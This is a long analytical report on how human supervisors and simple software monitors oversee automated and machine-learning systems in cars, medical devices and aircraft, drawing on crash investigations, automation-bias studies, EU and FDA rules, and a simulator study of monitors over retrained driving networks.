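Experiments support ETSC on this point. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable assisted car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to respond to a bag or a stationary dummy car in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some had expected the car to deal with it. If drivers in general crashed at this rate, the hazard would be rated C3, the worst level of controllability.

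Many drivers also look away from the road. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements*, studied 290 occasions on which drivers took over from Tesla's level 2 system. With Autopilot on, 22% of glances down or towards the centre console lasted more than two seconds, compared with 4% in manual driving.

Drivers can learn from a car's warnings how much inattention the system allows. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. As the weeks passed, they learned to respond just enough to silence each warning, so fewer warnings escalated, but they did more things unrelated to driving around the time of each one.

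The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring in level 2 cars, so each maker decides what counts as paying attention. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, shows the risk of this in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The report covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total.

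In the first crash, in San Antonio, the driver was following navigation directions on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Ford's software warned a driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so it classed him as attentive. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

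Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, is stricter. To earn top marks, a car must detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A car that met this standard would probably have caught the San Antonio driver. UN Regulation No. 171 also allows a driver to count as attentive again after as little as 0.2 seconds, though it requires makers to deal with repeated short glances away.

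The second driver, in Philadelphia, was impaired by alcohol and was probably using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver read a phone in the same position, the camera consistently recorded that driver as looking through the windscreen.

Both drivers also had to compensate for a limitation they may not have known about. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to brake for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges could cause false alarms. This leaves the driver to brake for those vehicles. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the limitation, and a driver who has not been told about it cannot know to watch for it.

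### The Uber crash in Tempe

A professional supervisor can fail in the same way. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene. The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes.

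According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at about 44 mph. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would keep moving steadily across the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

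Uber's system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before responding. Uber had added this delay because the system produced false alarms, and it expected the operator to act in the meantime. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. At 44 mph, a car covers almost 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have slowed it to below 20 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

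Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber had removed other safeguards. The Volvo's automatic emergency braking and its system for detecting whether the driver was alert both switched off when Uber's computer was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

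The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

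### The Autopilot recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot might not do enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had been investigating since 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla sent out a software update that made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The recall did not require Tesla to make Autopilot better at detecting obstacles.

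NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 crashes. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these, and for at least ten seconds in 19. Drivers in those 59 crashes had time to react, so an earlier warning from the car would have helped only if it had made them look.

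The agency also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It knew of about 20 crashes in updated cars and noted that drivers could reverse part of the update. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which an Autopilot user had reached for a dropped phone, and awarded about $243 million against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict suggests that naming the driver as the monitor does not always protect the maker in court.

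Some drivers still get around the monitoring. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel. Some had fooled the cabin camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads or photographs of themselves. The videos cannot show how common this is. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD", Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A driver who is too tired to drive is probably also too tired to supervise the system.

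The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, nevertheless approved a European version of FSD in April 2026. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep them ready to take over immediately. RDW tested the system for more than 18 months and says that strict, continuous monitoring of the driver makes it safer than other assistance systems. RDW also warns that the American and European versions are not comparable, so American crashes are only indirect evidence about the European version.

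RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that the authority's assessment used data from recent Teslas without the system. The comparison is sensible, but outsiders can't check it because, Popa reports, the assessment has been confidential at Tesla's request since 2024. ETSC argued in a letter to ministers that no public evidence shows a benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety similarly found, in a study of Nissan and BMW cars, that adding level 2 assistance to such features did not lower crash rates.

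Seven EU countries now allow Tesla's system (Auto Bild, *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?*). A vote of all member states on EU-wide approval may take place on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). France plans to vote in favour (Reuters, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*, 2026).

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A doctor usually has more time than a driver. The American exclusion for decision-support software depends on this, because it covers only advice whose basis a doctor can see and has time to review. Much of the evidence on whether doctors catch bad advice comes from studies of reading scans, where the doctor has a similar role but the exclusion does not apply.

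In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

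| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| 5 very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The tendency to follow a machine's wrong answer is called automation bias. More experienced radiologists resisted it better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Since 70% of the later suggestions were right, someone who accepted them all would have scored 70%. Weighting each group's accuracy after right and wrong suggestions by the same 70:30 split gives about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the most experienced. As monitors, the most experienced therefore added almost nothing, and the inexperienced made the result worse.

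The experiment probably exaggerates the harm in a clinic, because a good AI system is wrong much less than 30% of the time and no patient's health depended on the answers. But doctors could also become less watchful when errors are rarer.

Training doctors to use AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The group that received sound advice on every case scored 85%, while the group that received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%.

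Doctors can also trust a machine too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with help from an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. The system's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own information. A person monitoring a machine needs to know when to disagree with it, which is harder than being generally trusting or generally sceptical.

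*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, a person and an AI system together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

The person and the AI together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to accept help with it. This is a problem for rules that rely on human monitors, because once a learned component is good enough to be worth using, people may no longer be able to usefully correct it. But the experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and a safety monitor could be worth having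 even if it lowered the average slightly, provided it caught the few errors that would kill someone.

### The overseer in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to all high-risk systems, so it has to fit a robot's safety camera as well as software that ranks job applicants. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

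- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state

The article does not specify how quickly any of this must happen. Nobody could check each decision of a robot camera that stops a machine within a fraction of a second, so the overseer would mostly review logs and take a faulty camera out of service. Staff at an ordinary clinic could refuse to use the result of an autonomous retinal test or refer the patient anyway, but they lack the training to tell whether the software has read the image correctly. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" allows both arrangements, as well as weak oversight that consists mainly of paperwork.

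Article 14 names automation bias but requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a course on AI and still followed wrong advice. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border authorities can be exempt from this requirement.

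*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that there is a stop button and a training manual. An experiment could plant known errors in the overseer's work and count how many they catch. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer catches more than 90% of such errors, a company would need the overseer to catch 29 planted errors in a row, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. That is far less testing than the billions of flight hours needed for an aircraft system, although people who expect a test may pay more attention than usual.

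### Does human oversight excuse weak systems?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and lets vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the staff who use the algorithms.

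Part of his evidence comes from experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, in which online participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss court. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge the accuracy of its predictions or their own. Because the participants were not judges, the experiments show a general difficulty rather than how well courts perform. The evidence on legitimacy is mostly an interpretation of policies, and it is hard to know which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised oversight.

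Green wrote about government decisions, but his argument fits assisted cars fairly well. RDW's case for FSD explicitly relies on a monitored driver, and Uber made its operator responsible for handling emergencies in which its software was designed to wait.

Well-designed review can catch errors, though. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, so they were not just being careful during a test.

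These workers had their own information, from the call and the family's records, much as the safety computer in the Munich research vehicle has its own lidar. They also had time and a recognised way to disagree. The San Antonio driver could have seen the stationary car himself, but he would have had to look up and react within seconds.

Changing the order of work can make people rely less on a machine. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked some veterinary radiologists to record a provisional answer before they saw the AI's. Those radiologists agreed with the AI less often, but they rejected its right answers as well as its wrong ones. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reduced overreliance by, for example, making participants decide for themselves or wait before they got the AI's help. Participants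 liked the most effective designs least, so a company competing for customers has a reason to leave them out.

Green would still allow human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny. A vehicle authority could apply the same standard by asking a carmaker to test how often ordinary drivers catch the system's mistakes after weeks of use, and by publishing the results.

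## Whether the rules cause the division of roles

Safety rules favour some roles for machine learning over others, but makers might have chosen those roles anyway. A company may sell a stroke alert rather than an autonomous test because the FDA requires less evidence for an alert, because hospitals will pay for it, or because it is easier to build. The most useful evidence comes from comparing similar products under different rules, and from makers who have explained their designs.

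The division of roles differs by industry. Most AI medical devices assist a clinician or supply information. Airliners contain almost no learned components. In the United States, many cars have learned driving systems, usually with a human driver monitoring them.

### What AI medical devices do

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026, 76% of them in radiology. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. The FDA's list doesn't record a device's role, so researchers have to work it out from the maker's description.

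*Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025) classified 104 devices that the FDA authorised between May 2021 and April 2023 by the software's role. In 52%, the clinician had to confirm the software's finding or decision. Another 27% supplied information on their own, such as a measurement, and 21% supplied a decision. The mix was roughly similar among 49 devices authorised by February 2020, of which 47% needed confirmation, 24% supplied information and 29% supplied decisions.

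Fewer devices act than these figures suggest, because a triage alert counts as a decision under this scheme. Most of the 14 earlier "decision" devices were triage software, and radiologists still read every scan the software checks.

The counts also depend on how makers word the stated purpose, since a maker that wants its product classed as an aid writes that the clinician makes the final decision. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out a similar problem in European law, which uses the intended purpose to distinguish software that informs a decision from software that drives it, even though the software's real influence depends on how people behave. If a busy radiologist accepts every suggestion, an "assistive" device is in effect making the diagnosis. The rules may therefore have changed how devices are labelled more than how clinicians and software divide the work.

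### Why triage software spread

The FDA opened its classes for triage software and autonomous retinal tests within a few months of each other in 2018, so the two can be roughly compared. By June 2026 the triage class had 85 further clearances from 27 groups of companies, according to Alshahrani, more than any other AI class opened in this way. The FDA's ophthalmic panel, which reviews retinal tests, had only ten AI listings of any kind. Triage software needs less evidence, so you would expect this difference if evidence requirements influenced what companies built.

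The figure of 85 overstates the number of products, because each new version or use can have its own listing. Aidoc, an Israeli company, has 35 listings for six product names, mostly because it got its triage software cleared for one finding after another.

The two classes also differ in ways that have little to do with the FDA. Hospitals store huge numbers of scans in standard formats, and a company can adapt the same triage product to blood clots, bleeding and fractures, while a retinal test has fewer uses. Payment may also have helped triage products. From October 2020 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, offered hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using Viz.ai's stroke alert. But autonomous retinal tests got their own billing code in 2021, so monitors were not the only devices insurers paid for.

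American billing codes now sort AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, as *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* explains. The categories depend on how much of the doctor's work the machine does, and an assistive service doesn't reduce that work. Insurers could use these categories to pay differently for each role. To show that payment caused the triage boom, researchers would need to compare hospitals' earnings from each kind of product with the dates when companies entered the market.

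Companies tend to enter device classes that another company has opened. Of the 40 De Novo grants on the AI list, 22 led to a total of 181 later clearances. Of the 19 grants made before 2023, 16 led to later clearances. Only 1.5% of radiology devices came through De Novo or full approval, compared with 11.2% of other AI devices. Alshahrani suggests this is because radiology has many earlier devices, and a new product can usually claim to be equivalent to one of them. However, a class may also attract followers because its first product sold well.

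Making a device more autonomous can raise the regulatory burden considerably. The FDA official Agler (2026) warned developers in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, slides for a military health conference, that adding autonomy to a class II device may mean it needs full premarket approval. This doesn't always happen, and one of her examples, Moon Surgical's Maestro, has an ordinary clearance number. Maestro is a surgical robot that tracks instruments with machine learning and moves the camera by itself to keep them in view. It acts only on the camera, and the surgeon is watching the picture.

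### Different countries, and software outside device law

In Europe, software can remove some chest X-rays from a radiologist's worklist. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, does this for films it classifies as normal with high confidence, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. The product launched in 2022 with a class IIb certificate, according to *Oxipit*, a page by its new owner, Sectra. In the United States, triage software may not remove a case from the queue.

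Aidoc is taking a more cautious approach in the US with First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* reports that the FDA has given First Read a designation for promising technology, which is not permission to sell it.

The contrast fits the idea that rules shape the role machine learning is given, but two products from different companies are weak evidence. An American maker could also ask the FDA to open a new class for autonomous X-ray reading. MedImaging International's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement* (2022) attributes autonomy in imaging to understaffed radiology departments rather than to rules. A shortage of radiologists could explain why hospitals want such a product, but not why a maker can sell it in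 one place before another.

European data-protection law, by contrast, gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* examines how this right applies to medical AI with different degrees of automation. A hospital may therefore keep a doctor involved for legal reasons unrelated to device safety.

Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026) made a larger comparison in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorting 1,357 American and 125 Australian listings by function. Alerts, risk scores and predictions, including triage software, made up 28% of the American listings and 16% of the Australian ones. Measurement tools were more common in Australia, at 21% compared with 6%.

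America's triage class may explain part of this gap, but differences in how the regulators compile their lists may also contribute. Australia's list includes 25 low-risk listings, most of them based on the maker's own declaration, while devices exempt from FDA review cannot appear on the American list. Even if none of those 25 were alerts, alerts would make up only 20% of the remaining Australian listings, so this difference could account for at most a third of the gap. Australia is also not an independent test, because more than half of its listings match a product on the American list, and the FDA usually listed the product first. Makers probably designed many of these devices for the American market.

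Software that the FDA has never reviewed offers a different kind of comparison. *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* notes that algorithms built into electronic health records have traditionally stayed outside the agency's scope, even though doctors may rely on them heavily. Epic, which supplies these systems, put a machine-learning sepsis alarm into hundreds of American hospitals without FDA clearance. The best-known examples of unreviewed software also warn or advise rather than act by themselves, which suggests that device law is not the main thing keeping machine learning in supporting roles. Doctors are responsible for their patients whatever the FDA requires, and hospitals have good reason to fear lawsuits over treatment that no doctor approved.

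That test is flawed because software qualifies for the legal exclusion only if it leaves the decision to a professional. There is also no public list of unreviewed software, so the well-known examples may not be typical.

In medicine, there is moderately strong evidence that device rules affect which class a company enters and how it words a product's stated purpose. Atman's chief executive also gave regulatory approval as a reason for letting written rules make the clinical decisions in its heart-failure agent, though that is one company. The evidence is weak that device rules are the main reason clinicians keep the final decision. Failed or abandoned applications would help most, because they could reveal companies that planned an autonomous product and later submitted an alert instead, but the FDA doesn't routinely publish them.

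### Airliners without learned components

Luettig and colleagues report that commercial aircraft contained no AI components in 2024, not even in their entertainment systems, and attribute the slow adoption to safety concerns. Researchers have nonetheless proposed many uses for AI in aviation. Of the 70 articles the team reviewed in detail, 39% concerned managing and operating flights and 34% concerned predicting when parts will need maintenance.

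If in-flight entertainment systems lack neural networks, as claimed, software assurance can't be the whole explanation. DO-178C sets no objectives for software whose failure has no effect on safety, so an airline could use a neural network to recommend films without tracing its weights to requirements. Low demand or the slow replacement of cabin equipment would more likely explain the absence.

The case that the rules cause the division is much stronger for functions that affect safety. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Carmakers faced a similar problem and put learned perception into millions of vehicles. Aircraft makers have tested learned landing aids and traffic detectors but have struggled to certify them. The technology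 is similar in both industries, but regulators require very different evidence before use. However, cars also have a greater need for learned perception, because they have to detect pedestrians, whereas an airliner can usually find a runway with radio signals and satellite navigation.

Some aircraft companies have explained why they avoid machine learning. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot that operates cargo planes from engine start to shutdown while a remote pilot supervises. NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, quotes Reliable Robotics' chief executive, Robert Rose, as saying "We don't use AI on the airplane." Rose said the company uses working algorithms that will meet the FAA's standards and existing regulations.

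Reliable Robotics' certification plan follows the same strategy and needs no special conditions or exemptions, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics’ Flight System Certification Plan*. Juerg Frefel, the chief technology officer, said that working within current rules lets both the company and the FAA move faster. The company could not have worked within those rules if it had used a learned controller.

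But Rose might have chosen conventional software anyway. He also told NBAA that no research problem remained, and compared finding the centre of a runway with the harder task of docking in orbit, which he and Frefel knew from working at SpaceX. He joked that "AI" is a name for an algorithm that doesn't work yet. If ordinary code can do the job, a company has little to gain from using a neural network, even if no regulator is involved.

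Jon Hanlon, director of maintenance and airworthiness at Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, gave a slightly different account. He described a fixed set of code modelled partly on machine learning. Engineers can learn from data on the ground and then write the aircraft's behaviour into the code. The learned component neither flies nor monitors the aircraft, so a count of the roles machine learning plays in flight would not include it.

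These statements are more convincing alongside EASA's report that high safety standards had led some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI. Company executives have a commercial reason to present their products as easy to approve, but EASA saw applicants change their designs.

### The X-62A and military flight

Military aircraft show what engineers do when civil certification does not apply. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. Machine learning agents began flying it in late 2022 in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agents had learned air combat in billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Two pilots on board switched between agents to compare them.

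In less than a year, the team went from installing the agents to mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. A civil applicant working to DO-178C's top grades would have to trace each change to a requirement and retest it before relying on it.

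A learned component controlled the X-62A, a fast aircraft that did not need civil certification. This supports the view that the rules, and not just the state of the technology, keep such components out of civil cockpits. It doesn't show that an airliner could safely do the same, because the X-62A flew with test pilots in restricted airspace and carried no passengers.

The engineers still added safeguards to the machine-learned pilot. The team wrote safety algorithms for it (Breaking Defense), and a safety pilot was on board to take control if necessary (DARPA, 2023). The aircraft also had a "safety trip" system. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said this system let the team fly an agent, update it with the new data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

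That is a strong engineering reason for using a monitor. The early flights had shown differences from the simulations, as DARPA expected, so the team needed to change the agents often. Because a trusted system enforced the limits, the engineers did not have to fully verify each new agent before takeoff. Simplex originally had much the same purpose. The pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights, according to DVIDS, a US military news service, but the team could not have known that beforehand.

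The military aircraft in this comparison also need airworthiness approval, but the Air Force grants its own, which can come sooner than civil approval. By February 2024, Reliable Robotics had Air Force approval for its remotely piloted Cessna Caravan, while the FAA had only accepted the requirements for its navigation and autopilot systems (Reed, 2024, *Reliable Robotics Autopilot Tech Earns FAA Nod*). That aircraft carries no AI, so the delay reflects what civil certification requires of automation in general.

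Of the three industries, aviation therefore has the strongest evidence that certification rules keep machine learning out of acting roles. The evidence that the rules cause engineers to add monitors is much weaker, because engineers also add them just to test new software. EASA and the FAA could strengthen the evidence by publishing anonymous records of projects that began with machine learning, including the assurance level each needed and the stage at which the applicant dropped it. If the rules are responsible, most of the abandoned projects should be at levels A and B, with far fewer at level D.

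### Learned driving in America and Europe

Tesla's driver assistance comes close to a direct test of vehicle rules. The company began offering Full Self-Driving to selected American customers in 2020 and later opened it to anyone who paid. Luettig and colleagues describe version 12 as a significant step towards end-to-end AI, in which networks handle the whole task from camera images to driving commands. Tesla needed no federal approval in the United States, but European drivers had to wait until April 2026. Before then, European cars had the capability but drivers could not legally use it, according to The Next Web (2026).

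European rules delayed Tesla's system and added to the evidence supporting it. The Dutch authority, RDW, carried out more than 1,000 test runs, spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. It now requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year.

The rules also changed how the car drives. In November 2026 RDW approved changes Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the system may exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Tesla has renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany's transport minister supports approval across the EU (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), but the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make further safety changes (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

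In both Europe and the United States, Tesla's learned software drives while a person supervises it and remains responsible. European rules for level 2 systems require a human supervisor, but no US federal rule stops Tesla from selling a car with ordinary controls that drives without one. Tesla had also given American drivers the supervising role years before it won European approval. Certification therefore can't be the main reason Tesla relies on a human monitor in the United States.

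The limits of the technology are a simpler explanation for the division of roles, since a system that sometimes misses an obstacle needs someone to catch the mistake. Liability is another explanation. A company that keeps the driver responsible can try to blame the driver after a crash, though this did not fully protect Tesla in a Miami court case. State permits for driverless cars also matter.

American law doesn't determine whether makers add a software monitor either. NVIDIA and Tesla sell in the same market, but NVIDIA runs a classical stack beside its learned one in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, while Tesla has promoted an end-to-end design. The difference may come from their customers. NVIDIA supplies carmakers that follow ISO 26262 and need evidence from their suppliers, whereas Tesla writes software for its own cars. A voluntary standard can therefore affect designs through contracts. It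 can also do so through the courts, where a maker may have to explain why it ignored normal industry practice. Because liability is partly a way for the standard to take effect, researchers can't simply treat it as a rival explanation.

It is also unclear how much of the cost incentive to divide the roles comes from the rules. A small checker would be cheaper to verify than a large network even without a regulator. ISO 26262's decomposition rules increase the saving, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

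Learned systems that monitor human drivers also spread before the law required them. American carmakers had voluntarily pledged to fit automatic braking, so the federal mandate did not cause its arrival, though it could still improve the technology. Europe's requirement that every new car have distraction warnings is a better example of a rule creating a monitor, but some makers had already fitted driver cameras to earn higher safety ratings or support hands-off driving.

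The need for learned perception explains where machine learning appears in a product better than any safety rule does. Cars use neural networks to recognise pedestrians both when software is driving and when it is monitoring a human driver. Insulin controllers mostly use hand-written rules, because a glucose reading is a single number that needs no recognition. The need for perception doesn't determine, however, whether a person or another program can overrule the result.

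For cars, there is strong evidence that rules affect timing and features, but only weak evidence that they decide which component acts and which monitors. The most useful missing documents are the carmakers' hazard analyses from before and after they added a monitor. If a planner's grade fell to QM when engineers added the monitor, and they recorded the saving as a reason, that would be good evidence that the standard caused the change. Carmakers treat these analyses as trade secrets, and European authorities that see them during type approval generally have to keep them confidential.

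## What a simple monitor adds to a learned actor's safety

Whatever leads a company to put a simple monitor over a learned actor, the safety of the result depends on how the two work together:

$$\text{rate of harm} = \text{rate of unsafe actions} \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{unsafe action}).$$

An unsafe action here is one that would cause harm if nothing stopped it. The last term is the share of this actor's unsafe actions that the monitor fails to stop, which can differ greatly from the share the monitor misses in a standard test.

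Suppose a learned driver takes an unsafe action once every 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of these actions, so the car causes harm once in a million hours. The company then retrains the network, which now takes an unsafe action only once every 50,000 hours. If the unchanged monitor misses 20% of the errors that remain, the car causes harm four times in a million hours, even though the network makes one-fifth as many errors as before.

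Counting the errors shows how this can happen:

| Per million hours | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions the monitor stops | 99 | 16 |
| Unsafe actions the monitor misses | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

Retraining removed most of the errors that the monitor was already stopping, which did not make the car safer. It also added three errors that the monitor can't stop, and these cause all the harm. If retraining had removed 80 of the errors the monitor stops and added none, the monitor would miss 5% of the remaining 20, and the car would still cause harm once in a million hours. A higher miss rate therefore doesn't by itself mean that the car is more dangerous. If retraining cuts the actor's errors by a factor of five, the car becomes more dangerous only if the miss rate rises more than fivefold.

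### Testing the two parts separately

The formula seems to reduce the driving needed to show that a car is very safe. Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that a car causes harm less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours of driving without harm. Showing that the actor takes an unsafe action less than once in 10,000 hours takes only about 30,000 hours without one. Engineers could then stage dangerous situations for the monitor. If it handles 299 in a row, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives roughly one harm in a million hours, with a hundredth of the driving.

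The shortcut works only if the staged situations resemble the actor's real errors. Retraining the actor changes those errors, so the monitor's old figure may no longer apply even though its code hasn't changed.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their actor was a single neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that turned sensor data into driving commands. Their monitor, written in conventional code, compared two consecutive scans from a simulated lidar to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked when the object came within braking distance.

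The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. They first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. Then they repeated the recorded trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash, to see whether it could prevent the collision.

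| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance, since each figure comes from at most 600 crashes. But with the monitor, the fifth version did worse at all four traffic levels, and the average rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. A prediction that assumed the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes for both versions would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

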